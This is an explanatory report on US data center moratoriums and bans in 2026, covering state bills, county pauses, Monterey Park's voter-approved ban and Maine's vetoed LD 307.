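# State data center moratoriums in the United States, 2026 to 2027

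## What a data center moratorium is and who decides on power, water and land

A data center moratorium is a temporary halt to approving or building data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run websites, cloud storage and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments usually adopt one to gain time to write rules. Towns and counties across the United States took up the idea in 2025, and far more did in 2026, when state governments also took it up. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor imposed one by executive order in July, the same month lawmakers in New Mexico announced a moratorium bill for the session that opens in January 2027.

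Most objections behind these measures concern electricity bills, water and land, and no single level of government controls all three. A county can refuse to approve a data center but cannot set the price of electricity, and a state can set only part of that price.

### Data centers and megawatts

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a brief for New York's Rockefeller Institute of Government, defines data centers as large facilities that hold the servers, storage and other equipment that computers and networks need. Much early computing equipment sat in closets in offices and universities, according to *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. Purpose-built halls replaced the closets and for years rarely strained local power supplies or drew much attention.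 Cloud computing made them bigger, and AI made them bigger again, because operators now pack more computing, and so more electrical demand, into each rack of machines. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* cites a federal estimate that data centers used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028.

The largest data centers are usually called "hyperscale", but definitions vary. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) sets the threshold at 5,000 servers, while New York's executive order sets it at 50 megawatts. Most state measures use megawatts.

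A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses electricity. An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to a steady draw of about 1.2 kilowatts. One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, so it equals the average draw of about 830 homes (1,000 ÷ 1.2). On that basis:

- 20 MW is about 17,000 homes
- 50 MW is about 42,000 homes
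- 100 MW is about 83,000 homes

The comparison overstates the electricity use of a data center that runs below capacity, because the calculation uses full rated power day and night.

*Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a legal survey of local moratoriums, gives the size of a single hyperscale building as 250,000 square feet or more, with a demand of 200 to 400 watts per square foot. A 250,000-square-foot building would therefore need 50 to 100 MW. A moratorium with a 100 MW threshold could miss such a building, while a 20 MW threshold would catch it. Many proposals are far larger. In Saline Township, Michigan, the utility DTE Electric won approval to supply a project of 1,383 MW, equal to the average demand of more than a million homes.

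A hyperscale data center runs around the clock, makes 75 to 85 decibels of noise outdoors and may employ only 50 to 150 people once it is open. It does not fit well into the zoning categories for warehouses, offices or light industry. According to Bommarito, this is the reason local governments give most often for a moratorium.

### Pauses, bans, conditional permits and withdrawn subsidies

Legally, a moratorium must be temporary, and the government must use it to actively plan for problems it has named. Without an end date, it becomes a ban. A place that starts with a temporary pause can end up with a permanent ban. Marshall County, Indiana, adopted a two-year pause in February 2025, and by August 2026 the National League of Cities, an association of city governments, had listed it among three places with permanent bans, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center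 moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

Requiring a conditional permit still allows data centers but removes the automatic right to build them. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, took this approach. Developers there could once build "by right", meaning the county had to approve any project that met fixed conditions. They now need a special exception, which officials may grant or refuse at their discretion. Withdrawing a subsidy is milder still. When the governors of Ohio and Illinois told state agencies to pause tax incentives for data centers, construction stayed legal but became more expensive.

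Some halts don't go through a council or legislature. An agency can delay decisions on applications, which has the effect of a moratorium without the public hearing or the deadline. A utility can also stop connecting customers. AEP Ohio began refusing new large connection requests in 2023, and the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* dates the end of that freeze to July 2025.

Local pauses most often last six months or a year. The better-drafted ones expire on a fixed date or when new rules pass, whichever comes first. Mason, Michigan, wrote its 90-day pause this way and lifted it in less than five weeks, after adopting a new zoning district. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day pause in July 2025 and has extended it several times.

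Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that pauses work only if officials use the time to gather data, make information public, and bring residents and companies together. The ordinances give mixed evidence on whether that happens. Bommarito read 348 moratorium texts, some of them about solar farms or battery storage, and found that 64 percent stated an intention to study the problem. But 59 percent did not define what they were pausing, and 77 percent made no exemptions, even for projects already under way. Officials seem to have written many of them in a hurry, as might be expected when a large project is proposed, residents fill the meeting room, and the zoning code has no rules for it.

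### Who decides what

Cities, and counties in most states, control land use through zoning. They decide what may be built where, and they can limit noise and require a minimum distance from homes. A researcher explained in Fortune (2026) that places without specific zoning rules for data centers use short moratoriums to hold off projects until they have them.

Local governments have this power only if their state gives it to them, and states differ in how much they give. Under "home rule", a local government may act unless the state forbids it. Under "Dillon's Rule", it may act only where the state has granted the power. Maryland counties have home rule, and several have paused data centers. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule strictly, and its supreme court struck down a county moratorium in 1975, so Loudoun County concluded that it could not lawfully adopt one. But Venable's *Data Center Moratoria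 Spread Across the DMV* (2026) records an outright pause in Front Royal and Warren County, Virginia, in June 2026. Texas counties generally have no zoning power, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026).

State utility commissions approve the retail electricity prices a utility may charge each class of customer. A commission can create a large-load rate class, with a separate price and contract for very big users, to keep their costs off everyone else's bills. Michigan's commission approved such terms for Consumers Energy customers with loads above 100 MW. These customers must sign 15-year contracts, pay for at least 80 percent of the power they reserve, put up collateral and pay a fee if they leave early. Tyndall and colleagues count 42 large-load tariffs that state regulators had approved by July 2026.

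Other state agencies issue permits for taking or discharging water and for air pollution, which data centers' backup diesel generators produce. A governor may be able to act on these permits without the legislature. New York's order suspends discretionary environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more but does not change local zoning.

In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network across several states or one large one. A big new customer has to wait while the operator studies whether the network can carry the load. The list of waiting projects is called the interconnection queue. New York's held nearly 12,000 MW of data center requests in May 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). Queues overstate what companies will build because a developer may file the same project in several places while it looks for the best site. Maryland has created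 a public registry, due to start in January 2027, partly to expose these duplicates. By June 2026, a backlog at the grid operator had put a 300 MW project in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, on hold even though no moratorium was in force.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power and long-distance transmission. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six grid operators under its authority to justify or reform how they connect data centers and other large users, and to prevent the cost from shifting to other customers. The federal government has little say over whether a particular data center is built. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced bills for a national moratorium in 2026, but as of July Congress had passed no data center legislation.

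A county that pauses data centers because of electricity bills is using its power over land to address a price problem. Krystal Oriadha, who chairs the council of Prince George's County, Maryland, and sponsored its moratorium, acknowledged this difficulty in the Inside Climate News article *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*. Her county shares a regional grid with northern Virginia, and she said residents already pay more because of the data centers there: "the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in." David Lapp, the state official who represents Maryland's residential utility customers, still thought the county pauses were useful because later projects would face more complete rules. State regulators were still writing rules for the cost of local wires, and federal regulators were still working on transmission and wholesale power.

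Lapp's argument about timing holds only if the regulators finish. Oriadha's argument makes a statewide pause the obvious next step if a county cannot protect its residents from a neighboring county's data centers. But a state on a shared grid has the same problem with neighboring states.

### The local wave

Prince George's County adopted a two-year pause on July 7, 2026, the longest in Maryland at the time. The dispute began with a plan to turn the closed Landover Mall into a hyperscale site, which drew protests and led the county to set up a task force. Oriadha wanted a full ban and called two years a compromise. Council member Tim Adams voted no because he thought two years was too long. The head of the county's chamber of commerce also thought so, and told the council that it had already spent an enormous amount of time on the issue, as The Banner reported.

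Officials in neighboring Montgomery County also disagreed over how long a pause should last. According to News From The States, the county executive ordered a six-month pause in June, and council members then proposed lengths from six months to two years before settling on 18 months. The final version applies to facilities of 25 MW or more, according to S&P Global (2026). On July 1, Frederick County paused approvals until the end of the year. Baltimore County had already acted in February.

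Elsewhere, a single project more often prompted the moratorium. In Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, more than 350 residents came to a board meeting on May 7 to oppose a 300 MW data center, and the board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day pause in June over electricity and water prices but exempted existing projects.

Counts of local moratoriums vary widely. Bommarito found 222 in 30 states as of April 2026, with the most in Ohio, Michigan and Georgia. About 207 of them mention data centers, and some were still only proposals. Of the 222, 59 came in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. At the end of June, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) cited a count by the news site The Information of more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023. Tyndall and colleagues gave a figure of 54 in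 July. In August, the National League of Cities found 76 attempts, most of them successful, while the Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a tally by the news site Heatmap of over 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centers.

The low figures are almost certainly too low. A tracker at Georgia Tech had found almost 40 local moratoriums in Georgia alone, more than half of the League's total for the whole country. The highest figure is broader because it includes laws that restrict data centers without pausing them. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) later counted only places with a moratorium or ban, and found nearly 500 in early October. It seems safe to say that there were several hundred by the autumn. The trend had not peaked by then, either. *California cities pull the plug on data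 centers* (Ortiz, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that California localities had passed or proposed since June.

Moratoriums are only one form of opposition to data centers. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks this opposition, estimates in *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. That total covers local opposition in general, so it does not measure the effect of moratoriums. MultiState, a firm that monitors legislation, judged in March that protests and refusals to rezone particular sites had disrupted the industry more than formal pauses had.

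### What the polls found

Gallup first asked Americans about data centers from March 2 to 18, 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent opposed building an AI data center locally, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed, and about a quarter were in favor. When Gallup asked the same question about nuclear plants, 53 percent were opposed, and that figure has never passed 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. Half of those who opposed data centers cited their use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. About a fifth cited economic costs such as higher utility bills. Supporters mostly cited jobs. Majorities in both parties were opposed, though Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed (56 percent to 39 percent).

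The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports lower opposition than Gallup but a steep rise, from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent between June 16 and July 19. The gap between the two pollsters in March, 71 percent against 49, probably comes from the form of the question. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer, while nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. The 12-point rise is the stronger finding because it compares answers to the same question. Views of AI in general hardly changed over those months, and heavy AI users were about as opposed to a nearby data center as people who never used AI.

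MultiState cites polling in which people did not strongly oppose data centers in general but did oppose one within three miles of home. It offers this as the reason pauses passed more easily in town councils than in state legislatures. Like a council, a legislature hears from people who live beside the site, but it also hears from districts that want the tax revenue.

### Fourteen state proposals

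Even so, the number of bills grew, and as of June 8, 2026, the Rockefeller Institute had listed proposals in 14 states. The table condenses that list and sorts it by size threshold.

| State and bill | Size threshold | Length | What it would halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, HB 1515 | 1 MW | Until July 2028 or until the grid has met all connection requests | New data centers |
| South Carolina, H 5526 | 5 MW | Until the legislature adopts an oversight framework | Local approvals |
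| Maine, LD 307 | 20 MW | Until November 2027 | New data centers |
| New York, AB 10141/SB 9144 | 20 MW | One year | Siting, construction and start of operations |
| Pennsylvania, HB 2533 | 25 MW | Three years | New "high impact" data centers |
| South Dakota, SB 232 | 50 MW | Until June 30, 2027 | Construction and expansion |
| Minnesota, HB 4888/SB 4298 | 100 MW | Until regulators report, and at least until July 2027 | New permits |
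| Oklahoma, SB 1488 | 100 MW | Until November 2029 | Construction |
| Vermont, S 205 | 100 MW | Until 2030 | Siting and construction of AI data centers |
| Wisconsin, SB 1061/AB 1099 | 100 MW | Until certain conditions are met | Operation |
| Georgia, HB 1059 | None | Until December 2028 | Local permits |
| Maryland, HB 120 | None | None listed | Construction and permits |
| Michigan, HB 5594/5595 | None | Until April 2027 | Approvals by local governments and the utility commission |
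| New Hampshire, HB 1265 | None | One year | Construction |

The thresholds range from the equivalent of about 830 homes to about 83,000, so the bills would stop data centers of very different sizes. Virginia's bill would cover even a modest server hall, while Oklahoma's targets the largest campuses. Wisconsin's bill differs from the others because it applies to operating data centers, and the Institute interprets it as covering those that already exist.

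The bills in Georgia, Michigan and South Carolina would forbid local governments to approve projects, so the state would temporarily take back a power it had given them. Opponents of a statewide pause in South Dakota objected on this ground. Lawmakers there instead passed SB 135, which protects the right of local governments to regulate or ban data centers themselves.

Only Maine's and New York's bills had passed a legislature by June. The Institute marks the other twelve as introduced, but Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026) lists the bills in Virginia, Georgia, South Dakota and Wisconsin as having already failed to advance.

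Published counts of states also differ, partly because of timing and partly because of what each includes. In March, MultiState counted 14 bills for statewide pauses in 11 states, and none had yet passed its first chamber. The Institute's June count of 14 covers states that had considered a moratorium, including those where the bill had died. Stateside also counted 14 states in the spring, but it included Kansas, which is not on the Institute's list and where the bill covers only counties short of water. In August, the law firm McGuireWoods reported in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) that moratorium bills had been introduced in "at least 15" states, whatever their outcome. The Institute's table also omits Illinois, where MultiState found a bill for a three-month pause. Adding Illinois to the Institute's 14 makes 15 states, and adding Kansas makes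 16.

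## A California city bans data centers outright

California does not appear on the Rockefeller Institute's list of state proposals. California's strictest measures came from cities, the first being Monterey Park, a suburb east of downtown Los Angeles. Its city council banned data centers by ordinance on April 20, 2026, and voters approved a separate ban, Measure NDC, on June 2. The magazine Governing described Monterey Park as the first city in the country to ban data centers by public vote. The city council of Coachella, a desert city in Southern California, passed a ban on August 26 without a public vote.

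### The project on Saturn Street

The developer HMC StratCap wanted to demolish a vacant office building at 1977 Saturn Street and put a data center on the 15.8-acre site. The old building had housed a bank's offices and a data center until 2016. The City of Monterey Park's *Public Review Draft Initial Study/Mitigated Negative Declaration* (2024), an environmental review required by state law, describes an early design for the new building. It would have had one story, 218,400 square feet of floor space and a maximum demand of 49.9 MW, just under the 50 MW threshold in New York's order. Fourteen 4 MW diesel generators would have supplied power if the grid failed.

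The project then grew. The City of Monterey Park's *1977 Saturn Data Center City Council Public Hearing Notice* (2025) lists it at 247,480 square feet, and Streetsblog LA's *Monterey Park to draft ballot measure banning data centers* (2026) reports 24 generators and demand still at nearly 50 MW.

The site borders residential lots to the northwest, where the developer planned a six-foot wall and a planting strip at least three feet wide. The 2024 site plan appears to put the generator yard about 183 feet from the residential zone. *One Big Loser in the California Primary is Already Clear* puts the distance from homes at about 500 feet. The first figure may be smaller because it is the distance to the edge of the zone rather than to the houses.

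Some residents were angry that nobody had told them about the plan. One of them, Steven Kung, co-founded No Data Center Monterey Park, which ran teach-ins and went door to door. Another resident, Jesse Damon, worried about air and water pollution and about noise that could disturb sleep, ABC7 reported in *Monterey Park neighbors push back on proposed data center*. The generators came up again at the council's April 20 meeting, where a single parent who lived a mile and a half from the site compared a long power cut to living near a group of parked diesel trucks with their engines running (Monterey Park City Council, *MPK City Council Meeting*, 2026, transcript).

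The city's own consultants had concluded in 2024 that the project's effects on noise, air quality, energy and water supply would be less than significant, even without measures to reduce them. But they studied the smaller design with 14 generators, and "less than significant" means only that an effect stays below a legal threshold, so neighbors might still hear the cooling equipment. In December 2025 the developer agreed to prepare a full environmental impact report, which would have examined these effects in more depth, but it withdrew the project by early April.

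The residents' electricity figures were roughly right but sometimes exaggerated. Yang, in *A Data Center That Uses More Power Than the Whole City*, put the project's annual demand at 434 million kilowatt-hours, or 1.7 times what all the city's homes use. A 49.9 MW load running all year would use 437 million, so the figure assumes almost constant full power. Kung said the data center would have tripled the city's electricity use, as Hayes reported in *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC* (2026), but Yang's figures imply a smaller increase. The project and the city's homes together would have used 2.7 times as much as the homes alone, and the city's total, which includes businesses, would have grown by a smaller multiple.

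Residents also told the council that the city should not add a large water user when they could water their gardens only on Mondays and Thursdays. One cited a University of Cambridge study that found surface temperatures near data centers rose by an average of 3.6°F after the centers opened. That result may not apply to Saturn Street, where an office building and an 847-space parking lot already covered much of the ground.

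### From a 45-day pause to a permanent ban

A California city usually needs public notice, hearings and two readings to change its zoning. Section 65858 of the state's Government Code lets a council skip most of this and prohibit a land use immediately while the city studies new rules. The council must find a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and it must pass the measure by a four-fifths vote, or four votes on a five-member council.

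The first pause lasts 45 days. After a public hearing, the council can extend it by another four-fifths vote. The usual first extension is 10 months and 15 days, which brings the total to a year, and a further extension can bring it to the maximum of two years. By then, the council has to adopt permanent rules or let the use resume.

Monterey Park had used this kind of pause before. In June 2024 it stopped new approvals in the business park around Saturn Street for 45 days, and staff then proposed the standard extension, according to Citizen Portal (2024). The developer's representatives objected that a long pause could endanger their plans. Later that year the council changed the zoning so a data center in the business park would need a development agreement, a contract the council must approve by ordinance.

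The council was due to consider the project in November 2025, but the developer asked for several postponements as opposition grew. On January 21, 2026, the council unanimously adopted a new 45-day pause. On March 4, it extended the pause to January 21, 2027 (City of Monterey Park, *Monterey Park City Council Places Data Center Prohibition on June 2 Ballot*, 2026), and voted 5–0 the same night to put a permanent ban to the voters.

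The developer withdrew within weeks. Mayor Elizabeth Yang said the company had confirmed that it would not contest the ballot measure, CBS News reported. Some residents still feared that the company or another developer would apply later, and council members worried that a temporary pause left it unclear whether data centers were still allowed in parts of the city.

On April 20 the council therefore voted on three ordinances with nearly identical text. One was an urgency ordinance that banned data centers immediately. Another was an ordinary ordinance that imposed the same ban more slowly, after two readings. The third would bring the zoning code into line with Measure NDC on the day the measure took effect, if voters approved it. Huang reported in *Monterey Park puts data center ban on June ballot* that City Attorney Karl Berger had recommended combining a pause, an ordinance and a ballot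 measure to put the city in the strongest legal position.

The ordinances label data centers a public nuisance and remove them from the zoning code's list of allowed uses. A business may still have a server room that serves only its own activities on the same site. City staff told the council that all three ordinances apply retroactively to June 21, 2023. The earliest date on the developer's site plan is about six months later, so the retroactive period would include it.

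Measure NDC amends Monterey Park's general plan, which zoning must follow. Its full text, in the City of Monterey Park's *A Resolution Calling a Special Election on June 2, 2026* (2026), covers any building, or dedicated space within one, that houses "a large group of networked computer systems" for storing and processing data. Unlike most of the state bills, the measure has no megawatt threshold, and it does not define "large". Voters approved it 10,321 to 1,362 (88.3 percent), according to official county results reported in Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

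### Who can repeal the ban

| Measure | Votes needed to adopt it | How long it lasts | Who in the city can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim pause under section 65858 | Four-fifths of the council | 45 days, and up to two years with extensions | The council, or it expires |
| Ordinary zoning ordinance | A majority of the council | No end date | A majority of the council |
| Measure NDC | A majority of votes cast | No end date | Voters only |

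The last column shows why residents wanted a public vote even after the developer had left and the council had promised an ordinance. Dave Jones, a resident, told the council that it had voted for data centers before voting against them and could change its mind again. In 2023 the city had indeed adopted a plan that expressly allowed data centers at another site.

The council put Measure NDC on the ballot under a section of the state Elections Code that lets it submit a proposition to voters without a citizens' petition. Once voters approved the measure, the council could no longer repeal it. The state legislature could still override the measure or the ordinances by passing a law that took precedence over local zoning.

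Coachella's city council adopted a 45-day pause on data centers in June and canceled a utility agreement with the developer, Stronghold Power Systems. In July it extended the pause by a unanimous vote, clearing the four-fifths requirement (Bluto, 2026), and in August it adopted a permanent ban. KVCR News' *Coachella becomes second California city to ban data centers as opposition swells* (2026) reports that the ordinance exempts some small data centers. Mayor Frank Figueroa wants a public vote on the ban because a future council could repeal the ordinance.

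### Tax revenue, jobs and property rights

HMC StratCap said its project would bring Monterey Park more than $5 million a year in tax revenue and more than 200 construction jobs, and it promised to build a public park, according to LAist. The developer's revenue estimate works out to about $250 a year for each of the city's roughly 20,000 households, a significant sum for a city budget.

Members of a construction laborers' union told the council that a ban was unfair to projects nobody had proposed yet. They wanted the city to judge each project through its normal planning process, where it could demand changes or refuse permission. Jones, who said he came from a union household, replied that other kinds of development would provide more jobs for longer.

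The environmental review supports Jones on permanent jobs. It estimated that up to 26 people would work in the data center over a full day. City rules would normally have required 848 parking spaces for a building of that size, but the developer asked to provide 68 because there would be so few workers. Jones's argument also depends on another developer wanting the site, however, and the office building had lost its last occupant in 2016.

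Stronghold's chief executive told Coachella's city council that the first phase of the company's campus could produce an estimated $54 million a year in public revenue, including money for schools and the local water district. The council banned data centers anyway, citing the area's strained water supply and electrical infrastructure, as well as noise and pollution.

HMC StratCap's lawyer, James Pugh, also wrote to the Monterey Park council on February 4 that a ban would take the company's property without compensation, in breach of the US and California constitutions. He accused the city of violating due process by reversing its position under political pressure. As recently as November, he wrote, city staff had found that the project would have no significant environmental effects. He also argued that because the project was the only data center proposed in the city, the supposedly general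 ban targeted only HMC StratCap and violated its right to equal protection.

Berger replied in the City of Monterey Park's *Response to Your February 4, 2026 Letter Regarding Agenda Item 9.A* (2026) that the company had never had a right to approval. The project needed a zone change and a development agreement, both legislative decisions that courts rarely disturb. He added that the developer had asked for the delays itself and had then failed to hold the community meetings it promised.

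Berger's argument about approval seems stronger, since a company that needs a zone change cannot count on getting one. Pugh's complaint that the city singled out his client is harder to dismiss, because the council acted during a fight over one site. The company withdrew, so these claims were not tested in Monterey Park, although developers have sued local governments elsewhere.

The Pacific Research Institute's *Big Tech Lost in Monterey Park* objects to the ban's permanence. It compares today's data centers to UNIVAC, a 1950s computer that filled a room and had far less computing power than a modern smartwatch, and predicts that they will also shrink and become quieter. The comparison is weak, because data centers have grown even as the computers inside them became more efficient. The paper's better point is that if a quiet, low-power design were developed, the city would have to hold another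 election before it could approve one.

### Whether a ban moves construction elsewhere

Noise and diesel exhaust fade with distance, so Monterey Park still avoids both if HMC StratCap builds in another city, although people near the new site may not. The ballot question presented the ban as a way to "prevent impacts to electricity and water rates", but the site would have drawn its power from Southern California Edison, which serves many other cities. A data center in one of those cities could still affect Monterey Park's electricity rates, much as northern Virginia's data centers affect bills in Maryland.

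Edison had recently upgraded its nearby Mesa substation to roughly double its capacity, which helped draw developers to Monterey Park, according to Bisnow's *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban*. The ban did not change that capacity, which can also attract developers to neighboring cities. A speaker from a regional campaign group told the council in April that developers were pushing many projects in the City of Industry, which is also in the San Gabriel Valley. Alhambra, another nearby city, put its own ban on the November 2026 ballot, as Gile reported in *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot* (2026).

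A city can ban data centers and still have them next door, especially in a state like Texas, where counties generally have no zoning power. Ma (2026), in *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*, reports that the San Marcos council voted 4–3 for a ban on June 16, when no data centers were proposed inside the city limits but at least two were proposed just outside. This doesn't prove that the ban pushed any developers out.

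When data centers leave California, it is hard to tell how much is due to bans and how much to costs. The Real Deal's *East Bay city hits pause on data center development* (2026) cites a warning that the state's share of national data center capacity could fall from about 5 percent to 1 percent as other states approve projects faster. But a broker quoted there blamed high electricity prices and long waits for grid connections, which would drive developers away even if no city had banned data centers. A single city's ban also probably moves construction more than it reduces it, because demand within California remains large. Pacific Gas and Electric, the main utility in the north of the state, had received applications for 7,200 MW of new load, mostly around San Jose, and the Saturn Street project would have added less than 1 percent to that.

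Several other California cities adopted temporary pauses. Palm Springs approved a 45-day pause the same night Coachella passed its ban, after the Palm Springs planning director explained that the city's zoning code did not mention data centers. Rode's *Palm Springs joins other valley cities in temporary ban on data centers* also lists pauses in Indio, Imperial, Calipatria, El Monte, Baldwin Park and Desert Hot Springs, the last of which had already extended its pause to the two-year maximum.

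In 2026, California lawmakers worked on bills to curb the effects of data centers' water and power use. In early September, Golden State's *Regulate data centers?* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom might veto the bills, and noted that a veto would not stop cities from passing their own bans.

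## Maine's legislature passes the first statewide pause and the governor vetoes it

Maine's lawmakers tried to pause large data centers before the state had any. In December 2025, The Maine Monitor, citing an industry database, reported that the state had eight small ones, but developers had begun to propose bigger projects and residents were fighting them. The coastal town of Wiscasset voted in November 2025 to pause its talks about a data center, according to Route Fifty's *As data centers look to rural New England, Maine considers a moratorium* (2026). On December 16, the Lewiston city council unanimously rejected a $300 million, 24 MW data center in a historic mill complex. Residents had organized against it in one weekend, and council members complained that many of their questions had gone unanswered.

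Two other projects were further along, both on sites that had lost their main employer. The technology company LiquidCool Solutions planned a data center in a warehouse at the former Loring Air Force Base in northern Maine. The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring* reports that the local utility had agreed to supply 24 MW on top of the 2 MW already available in the building. The other project was a $550 million data center in a closed paper mill in Jay, in western Maine. The governor eventually vetoed the statewide pause because of the Jay project.

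### What LD 307 would have done

The bill, LD 307, started as a "concept draft", a placeholder without working text. The legislature's energy committee added the moratorium in March 2026, after the bill's public hearing, so the moratorium itself never had one.

The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* contains the terms lawmakers later passed. Until November 1, 2027, they would have barred towns, state agencies and quasi-independent state bodies from accepting applications for data centers with a load of 20 MW or more, or approving their development, construction or operation. Developers could not have gone through review during the pause, so in practice it would have delayed construction past its end date.

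Projects that still needed a permit would have had to wait, but the bill would not have canceled permits that agencies had already issued. It also covered data centers inside larger buildings, including converted mills and warehouses. Loring's planned 26 MW data center exceeded the limit, although its developer could have built a smaller one.

LD 307 had no emergency clause, and an ordinary Maine law takes effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns. The pause would therefore have started in the summer of 2026 and lasted about 15 months.

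During that time a new Data Center Coordination Council would have drafted policy. The state's energy commissioner would have chaired it, with 13 other members from state agencies, utilities, local government, an alliance of the Wabanaki tribes, an environmental group and a labor union. Its tasks would have included reviewing the nondisclosure agreements used in data center proposals and finding ways to keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills, such as charging impact fees or requiring data centers to use less power when the grid is short. The bill gave the council a budget of $95,000 and a deadline of February 1, 2027, which would have left the legislature nine months to turn the recommendations into law before the pause ended.

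Before an early Senate vote, Senator Mark Lawrence argued that Maine needed time to understand how data centers would affect it, because states that already had them had seen "tremendous impacts" (Budion, 2026, *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*). On April 14 the House enacted the bill 79–62 and the Senate followed 21–13, according to the Sun Journal. Nearly all Democrats voted for it. Maine's was the first state legislature to pass a moratorium on data centers.

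### The paper mill in Jay

The Androscoggin Mill in Jay once employed more than a thousand people. It closed in 2023, and its new owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, looked for another use for the buildings. Bangor Daily News' *Proposed Maine data-center ban would kill plans for an old paper mill* (2026) reports that a national company, Sentinel Data Centers, had agreed to occupy a million square feet on two floors, with work due to start in July 2026.

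Governor Janet Mills said the project would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The permanent figure is believable because it is in line with the usual staffing of a hyperscale building. But it is small for the size of the investment, about $5.5 million per job, and would replace no more than a tenth of the jobs the mill had at its height. The property tax probably mattered more to the town budget than the jobs did.

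Mills wanted the bill to exempt Jay. Emails obtained by the Bangor Daily News show that her office worked closely with the developer on the exemption. According to O'Connor, in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'*, Tony McDonald, who led the project for JGT2, told Jay's town manager in March that he had drafted an exemption "at the Governor's request". He also said Mills wanted a letter of support from the town, and town officials wrote one.

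Lawmakers voted down the exemption before they passed the bill. IT Brew (2026) describes the amendment as an exception for existing and planned projects like Jay's, and says it was "soundly defeated". An exception that broad would have left the pause with little effect, because nearly all the large projects that worried people in Maine were planned ones. Supporters of the bill also doubted that the Jay project was as solid as Mills believed. Seth Berry, a former state representative who runs Our Power, a ratepayer group that campaigned for the pause, said the project's backers had offered only promises.

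### The veto and the failed override

Mills vetoed LD 307 on April 24. In her message to lawmakers (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" given the effects of very large data centers on the environment and electricity rates in other states, and said she would create a council by executive order to study the subject. She objected that the bill had no exemption for Jay and said she would have signed it with one.

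She gave several reasons for treating Jay differently. Earlier plans for the mill had failed, and the town had then worked on this one for two years. The project was under contract and had received several permits. It would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which she said would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent, including higher utility bills. Jay, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written to ask for an exemption.

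The developer had solicited some of that support. The day after the bill passed, McDonald sent the town manager a draft letter backing a veto. He wrote that someone had asked him to get letters that would "help give the Governor 'cover'" against the many emails urging her to sign. Jay's selectmen, the town's elected board, quickly signed a letter. A spokesperson for Mills disputed McDonald's account and said asking for local views was standard practice and especially useful because the moratorium had never had a public hearing.

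Jay had spent two years on the project and had good reason to want it, and the emails don't show that its support was fake. But the letters are weaker evidence of what the wider region thought. Berry, on the other side, said his group had helped organize nearly 6,880 letters, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026), and called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse".

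Overriding a veto in Maine takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. With the same turnout as on April 14, supporters would have needed 94 votes in the House, 15 more than they had, and 23 in the Senate, 2 more than they had. As pressure for an override grew, McDonald asked an electrical workers' union that favored the project to speak up for Mills. The override failed on April 29. Mills ended her US Senate campaign within days of the veto.

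Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, also vetoed a data center bill, H.727. He thought existing rules were sufficient. Mills made a milder version of this argument when she wrote that any data center in Maine would still have to meet the state's "stringent and comprehensive" environmental standards. But she wanted new rules and a pause while the state wrote them, and her disagreement with the legislature was about one building.

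### Should a pause spare a project already under way?

The case for exempting Jay is partly about fairness. The town and the developer had followed the existing rules, spent two years on the plan and obtained permits. An operator that can build in another state doesn't have to wait out a 15-month delay, as McDonald had warned Jay's select board in March. If the operator had gone elsewhere, the pause would have hurt mainly Jay, which had already lost its mill.

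Loring had the same complaint as Jay. It had also lost its main employer, and its developer had a power agreement with the utility. Exempting only Jay would have helped one struggling town and left another under the pause, apparently because the governor knew Jay's case better. She mentioned in her message that she was a longtime resident of Jay's county.

If Jay's residents accept the noise, traffic and water use, there is a good argument for letting them have the project, but they can't accept higher electricity bills on behalf of everyone else in Maine, or in the rest of New England, which shares a grid. Mills answered that the developers were committed to avoiding effects on ratepayers by using the mill's existing equipment. That may have been true, but reusing equipment doesn't determine where the extra power comes from or how it affects prices, two questions the council was supposed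 to study.

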